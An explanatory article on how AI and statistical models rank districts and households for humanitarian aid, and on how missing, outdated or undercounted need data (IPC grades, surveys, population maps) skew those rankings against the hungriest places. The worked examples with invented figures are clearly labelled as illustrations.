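# Setting objectives for AI-driven humanitarian aid when the poorest places have the least data

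## What aid allocation systems decide, and the goals they are given

Humanitarian aid allocation is the choice of which places, households and people receive food, cash or other relief when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. Aid agencies and governments now use statistical models to help make part of that choice. A typical system ranks places, such as districts, by estimated need, then ranks households or people within the neediest ones. The agency gives aid in that order until the money runs out. Many of the estimates come from machine learning. Models trained on surveys, satellite images, phone records or market prices estimate need where nobody has measured it, or forecast where it will rise.

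Humanitarian funding falls far short of need, so agencies must choose whom to help. Each December the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) publishes a Global Humanitarian Overview, which totals the needs and response plans of countries in crisis. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026), the new edition counts 234 million people in need of emergency assistance, and the UN is asking donors for $37 billion to help 148 million of them. That is $250 a person for the year, and it leaves out 86 million people even if donors pay in full. The 2026 appeal had raised only 45% of its target by early December. allAfrica (2026), republishing a UN news report, adds that the 2027 money would fund 29 plans in 41 countries, with a larger share for people with the most severe needs. During 2026 agencies reached 95 million people,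 while 31 million people with severe needs received nothing.

The Global Public Policy Institute, or GPPi (2026), distinguishes targeting from prioritization in its evaluation of the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. Targeting means selecting communities, households or individuals according to a programme's aims and an assessment of needs. Prioritization means choosing among those people when money runs short. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) includes both decisions. Of 239 million people in need, the plans targeted 135 million for $33 billion, and agencies would help 87 million of those first if they could raise only $23 billion. Both decisions require a ranking, and both are commonly called "targeting".

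Aid cuts can be blunt. *Somalia* (Cuevas Gallardo, 2026) reports that 6.5 million Somalis were in crisis-level hunger or worse, and that WFP had money for one in ten of the people in urgent need. The agency had stopped emergency food aid in 30 districts, cut the number of health centres it supports from more than 600 to 120, and limited its nutrition programme to children, which left out pregnant and breastfeeding women.

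### The stated goal

Under the humanitarian principle of impartiality, agencies must act "on the basis of need alone" and help the people in the most urgent distress first (OCHA, 2023). Agencies may not favour or refuse anyone because of nationality, race, gender, religion, class or politics. The Red Cross movement proclaimed the principle in 1965, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1991. UN member states made a related pledge about development in the 2030 Agenda, which contains the Sustainable Development Goals. They pledged to leave no one behind and to "endeavour to reach the furthest behind first".

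The humanitarian consultant Marc DuBois explains in *Impartiality* (2024) that impartiality has two parts. Non-discrimination means not choosing people for who they are. Proportionality means giving aid according to the degree of need, starting with the most urgent cases, so it is not enough for an agency to find people with some need. DuBois thinks agencies take non-discrimination seriously but often neglect proportionality.

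Neither pledge is limited to people whose need has been recorded. A hungry family in a district that no survey team can enter has the same claim to aid as a hungry family in the capital, and a stronger claim if its hunger is worse. This part of the goal is the hardest to build into a computer system, which can only rank what it has some figure for.

The pledges also provide no formula for ranking needs. DuBois points out that different kinds of need are hard to compare, and asks whether cholera deaths in Zimbabwe, sexual violence in Myanmar or the destruction of homes in Ukraine is the most urgent case of distress. The principle puts the most urgent cases first, but it does not specify how many people with moderate hunger an agency should pass over to reach one person near starvation. At least at WFP, internal rules do not fully resolve this either. According to the official summary of the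 evaluation, WFP's framework for targeting and prioritization is largely fit for purpose, but there is limited strategic direction on how to prioritize under pressure. Whoever builds a ranking system still has to decide how to weigh these needs, because a ranking has to put one district above another.

### From a measure of need to a delivery

There are five steps between the goal and a family's meal. The first is choosing the need label, the recorded measure of need that a model learns to predict. The label might be a household's food consumption in a survey, or an area's grade in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from phase 1, minimal hunger, to phase 5, famine. Choosing a label is a judgement about what need is, and UN bodies' counts differ. WFP put the number of people facing acute food insecurity in 2025 at 319 million, well above the 239 million whom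 OCHA counted as in need of aid of any kind at the end of that year.

The model predicts the label from data such as rainfall, food prices, conflict reports, satellite images or phone records. The data coverage of each source is the share of places or people for which it has usable information. Analysts first train the model where they have both the data and the label, so that it learns how the two are related, for instance that hunger rises some months after the rains fail. They then use this relationship to estimate the label where they have only the data.

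An allocation rule then turns estimates into a list of recipients. It sets the budget, the size of each transfer, the cut-off score and which groups, if any, get priority. People can drop out at the last step, delivery, too. In Lebanon, according to WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026), a refugee family on the list learns of it by text message and needs a bank card and PIN to withdraw the money. The family must validate the card within a week of an invitation or risk losing the following month's payment.

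Later steps usually don't correct an error made early. If the label understates hunger among herders, a model that predicts the label very accurately will reproduce the understatement, and even a carefully applied allocation rule will then extend it to every herding district in the country.

### Systems in use

HungerMap Live is the best-known system for ranking places by hunger. WFP opened this public website in January 2020 to monitor food security in more than 90 countries, and from the start it used AI to estimate hunger where data were lacking. The April 2026 version covers more than 50 countries and adds forecasts for 16 "hunger hotspots". In its release statement, WFP said the system draws on more than 300 of its own analysts, IPC grades, government statistics, and climate, market and farming data, with modelling support from Google. The same statement said that WFP's data footprint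 had shrunk by 25% in a year as funding for monitoring ran short, so WFP was making more ambitious forecasts from fewer measurements.

*In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (Steinberg, 2026) describes how WFP staff used the platform to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district northwest of Mogadishu, where they gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's analysis in Somalia, said the agency knew of the danger before malnutrition led to displacement or death. This is the agency's own account, published on the UN's news site, and it does not compare Burhakaba with a district where staff worked without the platform. It does make clear that HungerMap Live supplies evidence about areas but does not replace assessment on the ground, and that staff decide which communities come first and whether a community needs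 cash or treatment for malnutrition.

In Lebanon, WFP and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, chose which refugee families would receive cash from June to August 2026. They gave priority to families who were poor, lived in the areas hit hardest by the recent conflict, or faced high protection risks, meaning threats to their safety or rights. To select individual families, they also used a formula based on the latest information about each household's economic situation. WFP used a similar mix of scores, categories and geography in 2025, when it aimed to help 660,000 Syrian refugees. In 2026 the agencies considered families known to UNHCR, using information from its reception centres, so a family that had never registered could not be ranked. They offered no separate appeals process because, they said, the cycle was short and the whole budget was already committed, so a family with a wrong score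 had to wait for a reassessment.

Other systems try to find people whom the records omit. The International Rescue Committee is testing AI and satellite imagery to locate children missing from censuses because conflict had moved their communities. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (2026), Annan, the organisation's research chief, expects the tool to find 10 to 20% more children for vaccination and to cut the cost per child by a quarter, though the pilot in Somalia had not yet begun at the time of writing. The UN's Disha initiative uses anonymised phone data to detect where people flee in a disaster (Geo News, *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, 2026). J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* describes how Togo's government and its partners first identified the 100 poorest cantons, then looked for the poorest tenth of households within them.

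In all of these programmes, people decide what counts as need, how big the budget is, how much each transfer should be, which groups take precedence and whether a rejected family may appeal. They leave the system to rank cases within those terms, and with 200 districts or 200,000 families to rank, the order has a large effect on who receives aid.

### Objectives and errors

An objective is the quantity that designers want a decision system to maximise or minimise, together with the limits the system must respect. "Reach as many people in need as $10 million allows" is an objective, and the budget is its limit. A loss function is a formula that scores how bad an outcome is, and the system tries to minimise that score.

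An allocation system may contain more than one loss function. The prediction model often minimises the average squared gap between predicted and recorded need. If it predicts that 50% of a district's people are hungry and a survey found 80%, the gap is 30 points and the penalty is 30 × 30 = 900. A district where need was never recorded adds nothing to this penalty, however wrong the model is about it. The allocation rule may minimise something different, such as the number of hungry people who receive nothing.

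To score the resulting list, analysts compare it with the people who are eligible, that is, who meet the programme's own definition of who should receive aid, whether or not the system recognises them. Two error rates are standard:

- exclusion error = eligible people not selected ÷ all eligible people
- inclusion error = selected people not eligible ÷ all selected people

Inclusion error and exclusion error have different denominators, so one can be low while the other is high. A programme that pays ten people, all of them starving, in a country with a million starving people has an inclusion error of zero and an exclusion error of almost 100%.

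Neither error rate depends on which eligible people go without aid, although losing aid harms some households more than others. Dunsch's *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* reports that, within six months of losing WFP food assistance, households in Lebanon were eating less, relying more on borrowing and credit, and reporting lower life satisfaction and mental well-being. The economic damage was greater among the most vulnerable households, who were less able to replace the lost food with their own money. A system that misses the worst-off half of eligible people would have the same error rates as one that misses the better-off half, but only the second would respect proportionality.

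### Meeting the objective and missing the goal

Suppose an agency's objective is to maximise the number of people who receive aid. With a budget *B* and a ration that costs *r*, it can reach *B*/*r* people, so halving the ration doubles its score. Managers under pressure have done something close to this without AI. An evaluation published by the UN Evaluation Group (2024) found that WFP had largely reached or exceeded its targets for the number of people assisted, but too often by reducing rations or the length of assistance, with consequences for food security and nutrition. The later evaluation of targeting also concluded that ration cuts had spread WFP's assistance too thinly and made it less effective. An optimiser with the same objective and control over the ration would cut it immediately.

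Counting recipients also favours people who are easy to reach. DuBois describes aid in South Sudan being concentrated around centres for the protection of civilians, while people elsewhere in more desperate situations received less. He also imagines an agency that cannot work safely in Region X, where need is greatest, and so helps people in the safer, less needy Region Y. DuBois accepts this compromise, provided the agency treats its absence from X as a failing and builds the security skills to go there. A system that maximises recipients per dollar would also choose Y, but its results would not count the failure to help people in X, so the agency would have no prompt to improve.

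The third way to miss the goal is to score the system only on people for whom data exist. An example with invented figures makes the size of the problem easy to see. Four districts have 100,000 people each:

| District | Share in need | People in need | Surveyed? | Phone ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20,000 | Yes | 95% |
| B | 40% | 40,000 | Yes | 85% |
| C | 60% | 60,000 | No | 60% |
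| D | 80% | 80,000 | No | 30% |

All 200,000 people in need are eligible, but the agency has only 100,000 equal transfers, one per person. Survey teams have worked in districts A and B but have never reached C and D, so the agency does not know the need figures there. Phone ownership falls as need rises, which will hamper any system that finds or pays people by phone.

Even with perfect knowledge, the agency could help only half of the people in need, so its exclusion error cannot fall below 50% without more money. If it learned the district figures but nothing about individuals, it might pay everyone in district D. It would then reach 80,000 people in need and 20,000 others, giving an inclusion error of 20% and an exclusion error of 60%.

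Now suppose the written objective is to minimise exclusion error among people with survey records, and assume, generously, that the survey identifies everyone in need in A and B. The system selects all 60,000 of them, which brings the recorded exclusion error to zero and leaves 40,000 transfers. If the agency spends these on other residents of A and B, 140,000 of the 200,000 people in need receive nothing, so the true exclusion error is 70% and the inclusion error is 40%. If it instead divides the 40,000 transfers equally between C and D and picks recipients by lottery, about 28,000 of them reach people in need. The true exclusion error falls to 56% and the inclusion error to 12%. The recorded exclusion error is zero either way, so the objective gives the agency no reason to prefer the lottery.

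## Why the places in greatest need are often measured least

Districts C and D have many real counterparts. Each year a network of UN agencies, the European Commission and research bodies publishes the *Global Report on Food Crises*, which counts people facing acute hunger in countries that need outside help to deal with it. The latest edition, coordinated by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and WFP (2026), has no usable figures for 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected, the lowest coverage in ten years. Eight of the 18 are countries, including Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Eritrea and Venezuela. The other ten are displaced populations, such as those in Algeria, Iran and Türkiye.

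These gaps made world hunger appear to fall. The report's total fell from 296 million people in 2024 to 266 million in 2025, a drop that FAO and WFP attribute mainly to lost data. Five of the places without a 2025 estimate had contributed more than 27 million people to the 2024 total, most of the difference. In the 30 countries and territories with comparable figures for both years, improvements and deteriorations nearly cancelled out.

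The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) uses a World Bank model to estimate that about 44 million of the 335 million people living in crisis-affected areas in 2025 were in countries without usable data. That is 13%, although the article also puts the share at nearly one in three, which doesn't follow from its figures.

### Why data go missing

War raises need and makes it harder to measure. Household surveys require interviewers to visit people's homes, and the fighting that keeps food trucks out usually keeps interviewers out too. Hunger analysis teams in South Sudan, Somalia, Nigeria and Yemen told Tufts University researchers that the gaps in their maps were largely due to insecurity, trouble getting political authorization and lack of money. In Sudan, where analysts confirmed famine in 2025, survey teams completed fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys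 planned for that year, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026).

Lack of money also limits data collection, and aid cuts have made this worse. WFP carried out 1.1 million survey interviews in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The number of its offices doing real-time monitoring fell from 35 in 2022 to 18 in 2025. Its teams also cut household surveys from two rounds a year to one and used smaller samples, so they can estimate hunger for a region but not always for a district within it. FAO's household interviews fell from about 170,000 to 118,000. These cuts save little, since all of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the UN's appeal for 2027.

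Aid for the five countries facing the gravest hunger fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025, according to *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026), and a senior FAO official warned that the cuts were also undermining data collection. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2026) gives an example from Somalia, where the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which tracks displaced people, covered the whole country in 2024 but expected to cover only four or five locations in 2026. IOM and UNHCR had each cut their data staff by around 40%. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could collect new data for the regional hunger assessment of March 2026.

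An old census causes errors even where surveyors can work. Surveyors rarely have a current list of every household, so they often select homes from the most recent census, as the World Bank's *Acquiring household survey data* explains. A settlement built after the census is not on the list, so nobody who lives there can be sampled. Analysts also use the census to convert survey percentages into numbers of people. If a survey finds that 60% of a district is hungry, and the census shows 50,000 residents where 100,000 now live, an aid agency will plan for 30,000 hungry people and miss another 30,000.

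Household surveys also leave out people who don't live in ordinary households, such as those in camps and shelters, on the street or on the move with their herds. The countries that FAO and WFP analysed have 85 million displaced people, but only 17 countries had separate hunger figures for them. In those 17, hunger was more severe among displaced people than among residents. This is some of the best available evidence that people missing from the data are worse off, though it comes only from places where someone collected data on them. There are no 2026 figures for refugees in Chad.

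Some governments don't want the figures known. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Ethiopia's government expelled the IPC in 2021, after the UN warned of a human-caused famine, and accused UN officials of meddling. FAO and WFP say the causes of the latest data gaps include difficulty getting permission to collect or share data, limited funding, and the low priority given to data collection. OCHA's data centre had to leave Ethiopia, Palestine, Myanmar and Venezuela out of its count of published need figures because the figures did not exist or were too sensitive to share.

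### The state of the surveys after the US aid cuts

A donor can also close a data source it funds. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, is a US-funded service whose analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger up to nine months ahead. It went offline in January 2025, when the US government paused foreign aid, and the interruption lasted through June. World Bank economists use FEWS NET assessments in their own hunger estimates, and for 2025 they had only one of the usual three rounds of assessments. When the service returned, FEWS NET (2025) promised to restore full coverage within months.

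Coverage shrank again in the summer of 2026. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that FEWS NET stopped updating its Somalia page and dropped Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen from its regular outlook in August. FEWS NET had also published nothing on the hunger crisis in Gaza since the previous autumn. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official who heads Refugees International, accused the government of hiding the damage done by its own aid cuts. The State Department said that country coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

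The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) have survived on a smaller scale. For four decades, the programme ran large household surveys of health, births, deaths and living conditions. The surveys covered more than 90 lower- and middle-income countries, roughly every five years, and provided an independent check on official records, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that in early 2025 the US government cancelled the programme's $236.8 million contract, which was due to run until 2029, and halted more than two dozen active surveys.

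The Gates Foundation then gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. The Population Reference Bureau's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and the programme had released six new datasets in six months. The archive remains free to use. But the DHS Program says its interim funding covers only selected services, some countries are still looking for money to run a survey, and the Gates grant ends in 2028. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

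The poorest countries depend most on DHS surveys. The surveys supply 57% of the data behind the UN's child mortality estimates for the least developed countries, compared with 16% worldwide. John Wilmoth, who directs the UN Population Division, said that without them there would be almost no data for certain countries.

Poverty figures are even older. In six out of ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old. OCHA's data centre checked 22 countries in crisis and found current poverty rates for 14% of them, outdated ones for 23% and none for 63%. An agency that wants to train a model on recent poverty data will have no labels for most of these countries.

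### Rural people on population maps

Before an agency can say how many people in a place need help, it has to know how many people live there. Many analysts get this number from a gridded population map, which divides the world into small squares, often 100 metres or a kilometre across, and estimates how many people live in each. Mapmakers start with census totals for larger areas and spread them over the squares. Some use clues such as buildings or night-time lights to estimate where people live.

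Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five such maps against records from dam building. When a large dam is due to flood an area, officials count the people who will have to move, and this count doesn't depend on the census. The researchers compared these counts for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries with the population the maps showed inside each reservoir's outline before the flooding. All five maps showed fewer people than the officials had reported, from 53% fewer in WorldPop, the most accurate, to 84% fewer in GHS-POP, the least accurate.

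Láng-Ritter and colleagues think the most likely cause is the censuses themselves, which miss people in remote villages and conflict zones and are often short of money. Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population. The researchers acknowledge that their sites are not a representative sample of rural areas and that they had no data to check maps for years after 2010. WorldPop's shortfall had already narrowed from about 80% on its map for 2000 to 32% on the one for 2010.

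The makers of the maps dispute the finding. In a published reply, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues argue that most of these people are misplaced rather than missing. The maps use water and building data that don't show how a place looked before a dam was built. A village that now lies under a reservoir appears as water, so the method assigns its residents to nearby squares. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the shoreline, and the problem affects 1.2% to 1.9% of the world's rural people.

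The reply is convincing about the headline figure. Such a map is most likely to fail on land that was later flooded, so errors there don't show that half of all rural people are missing. But the reply doesn't settle whether censuses undercount villages, because moving people between map squares doesn't change the census total. How much the error matters also depends on the decision being made. Placing people five kilometres from their homes will barely change a district's budget, but it could leave their village off a delivery list.

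### How far the pattern holds

Poorer countries have fewer poverty surveys. From 2002 to 2011, 29 of the 155 countries whose poverty the World Bank tracks had no poverty figure, and another 28 had only one. Economists found that countries with 10% higher household consumption had about 0.3 more surveys on average. The World Bank's *Filling the gaps in survey data for a world free of poverty* reports that the average country's number of income or spending surveys rose from 2.1 in 1998 to 9.9 in 2022, though upper-middle- and high-income countries drove most of the increase.

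The pattern does not hold among countries in crisis. OCHA's data centre checks whether each of 22 crises has current data of 20 kinds, including food prices, displacement, roads and health facilities. At the end of 2025, Mozambique had 90% of this data, and Afghanistan, South Sudan and Cameroon had 85%. Venezuela had the least, at 47%, followed by Syria and Burkina Faso at 50% each. South Sudan is far poorer than Venezuela, but it has a large aid operation that needs data, and agencies able to publish it.

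When their budgets fell, the agencies also sent their remaining staff to the most severe emergencies, and the share of data that was available and current across the 22 crises fell only from 74% to 68%. WFP stopped monitoring some areas that it thought less vulnerable, but this judgement risks relying on old information. Southern Africa had not usually suffered high levels of hunger before the El Niño of 2024 pushed several countries into emergency, and WFP has since announced the closure of its regional office there.

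These scores can overstate how well a country is measured, because it gets credit for a dataset with broad geographic coverage even if the survey was thin or missed the worst-hit districts. The average also combines categories with very different levels of data. Current data on conflict, roads and health facilities existed for all 22 crises, while food security, nutrition and poverty together scored 46%. Anyone building a model to predict need would therefore have plenty of input data but much less data on actual need to train it on.

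National income doesn't fully explain the accuracy of population maps either. Láng-Ritter and colleagues found no significant link between a country's income and the accuracy of its rural figures. So "poor places have less data" is a fair description of poverty surveys, but it doesn't reliably predict which crisis will have a usable hunger assessment. Better predictors are whether interviewers can get in, whether the government lets them publish and whether somebody is paying for the work.

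### Missing not at random

Data are "missing not at random" when the reasons a value is missing are related to the value itself. Let *Y* be the share of a district's people in need, and let *X* be information that exists for every district, such as phone ownership. Let *R* equal 1 if the district has a survey and 0 if it doesn't. P means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given".

- Missing at random: P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*)
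- Missing not at random: P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) ≠ P(*R* = 1 | *X*)

In the first case, among districts with the same *X*, whether a district has a survey is unrelated to its level of need, so analysts can estimate need in an unsurveyed district from surveyed ones with the same *X*. In the second case they can't, because two districts with identical phone ownership and rainfall may differ in whatever kept the surveyors away. If a militia closed the road to one of them, its people are probably hungrier than *X* alone would suggest.

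Nobody can tell from the survey records which case applies, because the missing values are the ones that would settle it. Occasionally a gap is filled, and the new data offer a hint. In 2025, hunger data became available again for the parts of Yemen under the Sana'a-based authorities after a two-year gap. That year Yemen also joined the list of countries with people in IPC phase 5. Conditions may have worsened, but some of that hunger may have existed earlier and gone unrecorded.

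### Filling in districts C and D

In the four-district example, the agency knows that need is 20% in A and 40% in B, but not that it is 60% in C and 80% in D. A common remedy is to fill each gap with the average of the known values, which here is 30%. The average need in C and D is actually 70%. The 30% estimate would be reasonable if surveyors had skipped districts by chance, but they didn't.

The agency now estimates 20,000 people in need in A, 40,000 in B, and 30,000 each in C and D, or 120,000 in all. It divides its 100,000 transfers in proportion, so A gets 16,667, B gets 33,333, and C and D get 25,000 each. Suppose that local staff can tell exactly who is in need, so that no transfer goes astray. The share of people in need whom the agency reaches in a district is then

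(transfers ÷ total estimated need) × (estimated need in the district ÷ true need in the district)

The first factor is 100,000 ÷ 120,000, or 83%, in every district. In A and B the second factor is 1, so the agency reaches 83% of people in need. In C the second factor is 30,000 ÷ 60,000, and multiplying the two factors gives 42%. In D, the hungriest district, it is 30,000 ÷ 80,000, which gives the lowest coverage, 31%. This gap doesn't show in the overall error rates, since exclusion error is 50%, the lowest the budget allows, and inclusion error is zero.

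Instead of filling in an average, the agency could drop C and D from the calculation or estimate their need from phone ownership. Phone ownership is 10 points lower in B than in A, and need is 20 points higher. A straight line through A and B predicts 90% need in C and 150% in D, which the agency would have to cap at 100%.

| Treatment of C and D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
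| Fill in the 30% average | 83% | 83% | 42% | 31% |
| Model them from phone ownership | 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Use the true figures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Share of people in need who receive a transfer. Dropping C and D also leaves 40,000 transfers over.*

This choice changes what the system is trying to achieve, because each treatment fixes how much a hungry person in an unsurveyed district counts. Dropping D gives hungry people there a weight of zero. Filling in the average gives a resident of D three-eighths of the weight of a resident of A, since the estimate is three-eighths of the true figure. The phone model gives unsurveyed people more weight than surveyed ones, because its estimate happens to be too high. An agency that wants everyone in need to count equally would have to write that into the objective and then find which treatment comes closest to it.

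Real institutions face the same choice. FAO and WFP left the 18 places out of their hunger total and warned readers not to interpret the fall as an improvement. The World Bank modelled them instead. Both are defensible ways to publish a statistic, but a donor who divided money according to the FAO and WFP total would give those 18 places nothing.

With good data, modelling will often be the best of the three, but analysts can only check a prediction where they also know the true figure. WFP and Google can now forecast households' food consumption 30 days ahead with 95% accuracy, according to a Center for Global Development article that WFP's head of food security analysis co-wrote. *When crises disappear from view* (IFPRI, 2026), which he wrote with a colleague, still argues that such tools can't replace regular household surveys. The phone model, for example, fits A and B exactly, so its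 recorded error is zero, but it is wrong by 30 points in C.

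## Errors in official need figures and in past aid

Even where officials have measured need, their figures can be wrong. A model trained on those figures as ground truth also learns their errors.

As before, let *Y* be the true share of a district's people in need and *X* the information that exists for every district. Let *L* be the recorded label and *e* its error, so that *L* = *Y* + *e*. With enough data, a flexible model that minimises average squared error will predict the average label among districts with the same *X*. Writing E for "the average of", that prediction is

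E(*L* | *X*) = E(*Y* | *X*) + E(*e* | *X*)

If officials overstate need as often and by as much as they understate it, the last term is zero and the errors cancel out. If they tend to record too little need in remote districts, the term is negative there, and the model learns to underestimate need in those districts. More data of the same kind won't correct this, and testing the model on districts held back from training won't reveal it, because their labels contain the same error.

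In a well-known example from US health care, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*) examined software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The developers used the cost of each patient's care as the label for illness. This worked well by some measures of accuracy, but less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients have less access to care. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

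The researchers could find this error because the hospital also had records of diagnoses and laboratory results. Hunger analysts have no comparable records to check their figures against.

### How an IPC assessment is made

Agencies and governments use the IPC grade, the most influential label for hunger, to guide about $6 billion of food aid a year. In each country a working group of analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions meets two to four times a year. The group starts from household surveys that measure hunger in several ways, such as what a family has eaten, how often it has gone hungry, and whether it has skipped meals or sold belongings to cope.

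These indicators often give conflicting results. A family that has run out of ways to cope may look secure on a coping index because it no longer has anything to sell. Eating wild plants is normal in some regions and a sign of desperation in others. The analysts therefore also consider food prices, conflict and weather, and debate in private until they agree on the share of people in each phase and a single phase for the whole area. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) contains special rules for famine and for areas that aid workers can barely reach.

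According to FEWS NET, an area is in a given phase if at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. A district with 19% of its people in phase 3 or worse is in phase 2, "stressed". At 20%, it is in phase 3, "crisis", and IPC guidance calls for urgent action. A difference of one percentage point can therefore affect whether donors treat a district as an emergency.

The rule can also hide large numbers of hungry people. Suppose that 19% of people in a district of 500,000 are in phase 3 or worse, compared with 21% in a district of 50,000. The larger district has 95,000 people in crisis but is graded phase 2, while the smaller has 10,500 and is graded phase 3. A model trained to predict the area grade would put the smaller district first. Training it instead on the IPC's published estimates of the number of people in each phase would avoid this mistake.

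WFP also has its own measure, CARI. Rose and Collins (2025), in *CARI and IPC Alignment Study*, contrast this algorithm-driven tool for households with the IPC, which classifies areas by consensus. Designers therefore have to choose between labels even within one agency.

### Whether the official figures are too high or too low

Many donors suspect that hunger figures are inflated. For *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, a study in *Nature Food*, Lentz, Michelson and colleagues interviewed 21 people who help produce or use IPC figures, and this was a common worry. One donor said that working groups had an incentive to exaggerate to attract money. Others feared that powerful interests might push up the figures for favoured areas. The IPC had asked the researchers to evaluate its system in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity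 of food insecurity*.

The researchers analysed nearly 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering 917 million people in 33 countries, and looked first at the 20% line. Most working groups round their estimates to the nearest 5%. Across thousands of areas, the number of assessments should change smoothly from one level to the next, because nothing in a harvest or a market changes abruptly at 20%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the counts at levels away from the line and compared it with the actual counts. If groups were inflating their figures to win aid, there would be more areas at or just above 20% than the curve predicted.

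They found the opposite, with 46% more assessments at 15% than the curve predicted, and fewer than predicted at 20% (by 3%), 25% (by 15%) and 30% (by 19%). The 3% gap could be chance, but the others are too large to be. The surplus at 15% was about as big as the three shortfalls combined, which is what would happen if groups had moved borderline areas below the line.

The 46% figure is the amount by which the number of assessments at 15% exceeds the number the curve predicts. In their discussion, the researchers describe it as the share of phase 2 areas that should probably be in phase 3, but their calculation doesn't support this. If the curve predicts 100 assessments at 15% and there are 146, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or about a third of the areas recorded at that level. It is a smaller share of all phase 2 areas, many of which are far below the phase 3 threshold.

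For 1,849 assessments in 15 countries, the researchers also had the survey indicators that the working groups had used. They averaged the indicators for each area and compared the result with the group's decision. Based on the averages, 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, while the groups had counted 226.9 million. Both totals count people again each time their area is reassessed. The difference of 66.2 million is 23% of the higher figure, which is the basis for the estimate that the IPC misses about one in five acutely hungry people. Undercounts outnumbered overcounts in 14 of the 15 countries.

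To get an upper limit, the researchers used only the most alarming indicator in each area, reasoning that a household hungry by any measure has a right to food. This gave 488.2 million people, more than twice the official number.

Borderline decisions account for only about 6.5% of the 66.2 million. Most of the gap comes from a broader caution, which is strongest where the indicators disagree most. The researchers found no undercount in phase 4 or worse, where the guidance is more straightforward. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks that working groups fear accusations of exaggeration, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". If she is right, donors' suspicion of exaggeration contributes to the undercount. But the researchers did not observe the meetings, and there are other possible explanations, such as groups lowering their figures because they expected food aid to arrive. The researchers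 could test this only in Afghanistan, where the evidence was weak.

The pile-up below 20% is strong evidence against the donors' suspicion on average, though an individual country could still be inflating its figures. The one-in-five estimate is less certain because it assumes that a plain average of the indicators is closer to the truth than the judgement of analysts whom the IPC trains not to take a plain average. An analyst who knows that people in a region always eat wild plants is right to discount an indicator that treats this as distress. The researchers dropped each indicator in turn and the gap remained, so one bad indicator can't explain it. But an earlier draft, *Global Population of Acutely Hungry is Underestimated by ¼*, put the share missed at one in four, which suggests how much the estimate depends on method. The study also can't show which areas are undercounted, and it leaves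 out every country with no assessment and much of West Africa, which uses a similar but separate system.

An undercount that grows when the indicators disagree can change how districts rank by need. A uniform undercount would leave the order unchanged, so it might not matter to an agency that only wants to rank districts. Suppose 30% of people in one district are in crisis, the indicators agree, and the working group records 30%. In another district the true figure is 35%, but the indicators range from 15% to 55% and the group cautiously records 25%. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to rank the needier district second.

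Successful aid also distorts the label. Hope Michelson, who led the analysis, said that if assessments are correct and effective, "they're always wrong", because the response averts the crisis. A district that stayed in phase 2 only because food arrived goes into the training data as phase 2. Unless the model also has data on food deliveries, it will predict that similar districts can manage without aid.

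### How UN plans came to count fewer people

A label can also change because somebody redefines need. The number of people in need in the UN's global appeal was 339 million in 2023 and 239 million in 2026. Displacement and hunger got worse by most measures over the same period, according to Lilly and Pearson's *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why* (2026).

Planners had narrowed the definition of need. They tightened the geographical limits of each plan and began to count only needs caused by a shock, such as war, a flood or an epidemic, and not those caused by long-standing poverty. OCHA counts people only if they live in areas at level 3 or above on a five-level severity scale. *Humanitarian year in review* (2025), by the humanitarian research network ALNAP, found that the number in need fell by 25% between the 2023 and 2025 plans, before the large aid cuts took effect.

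The total also falls when a plan ends. The plans and appeals that OCHA dropped from the 2026 edition had included about 50 million people in need the year before. Some responded to a single cyclone or drought, while others covered refugees whom the UN now planned to help through national plans. The total fell by roughly 60 million between the two editions, so these closures could explain most of the drop, although OCHA notes that some of the same people may have been included in other 2026 plans.

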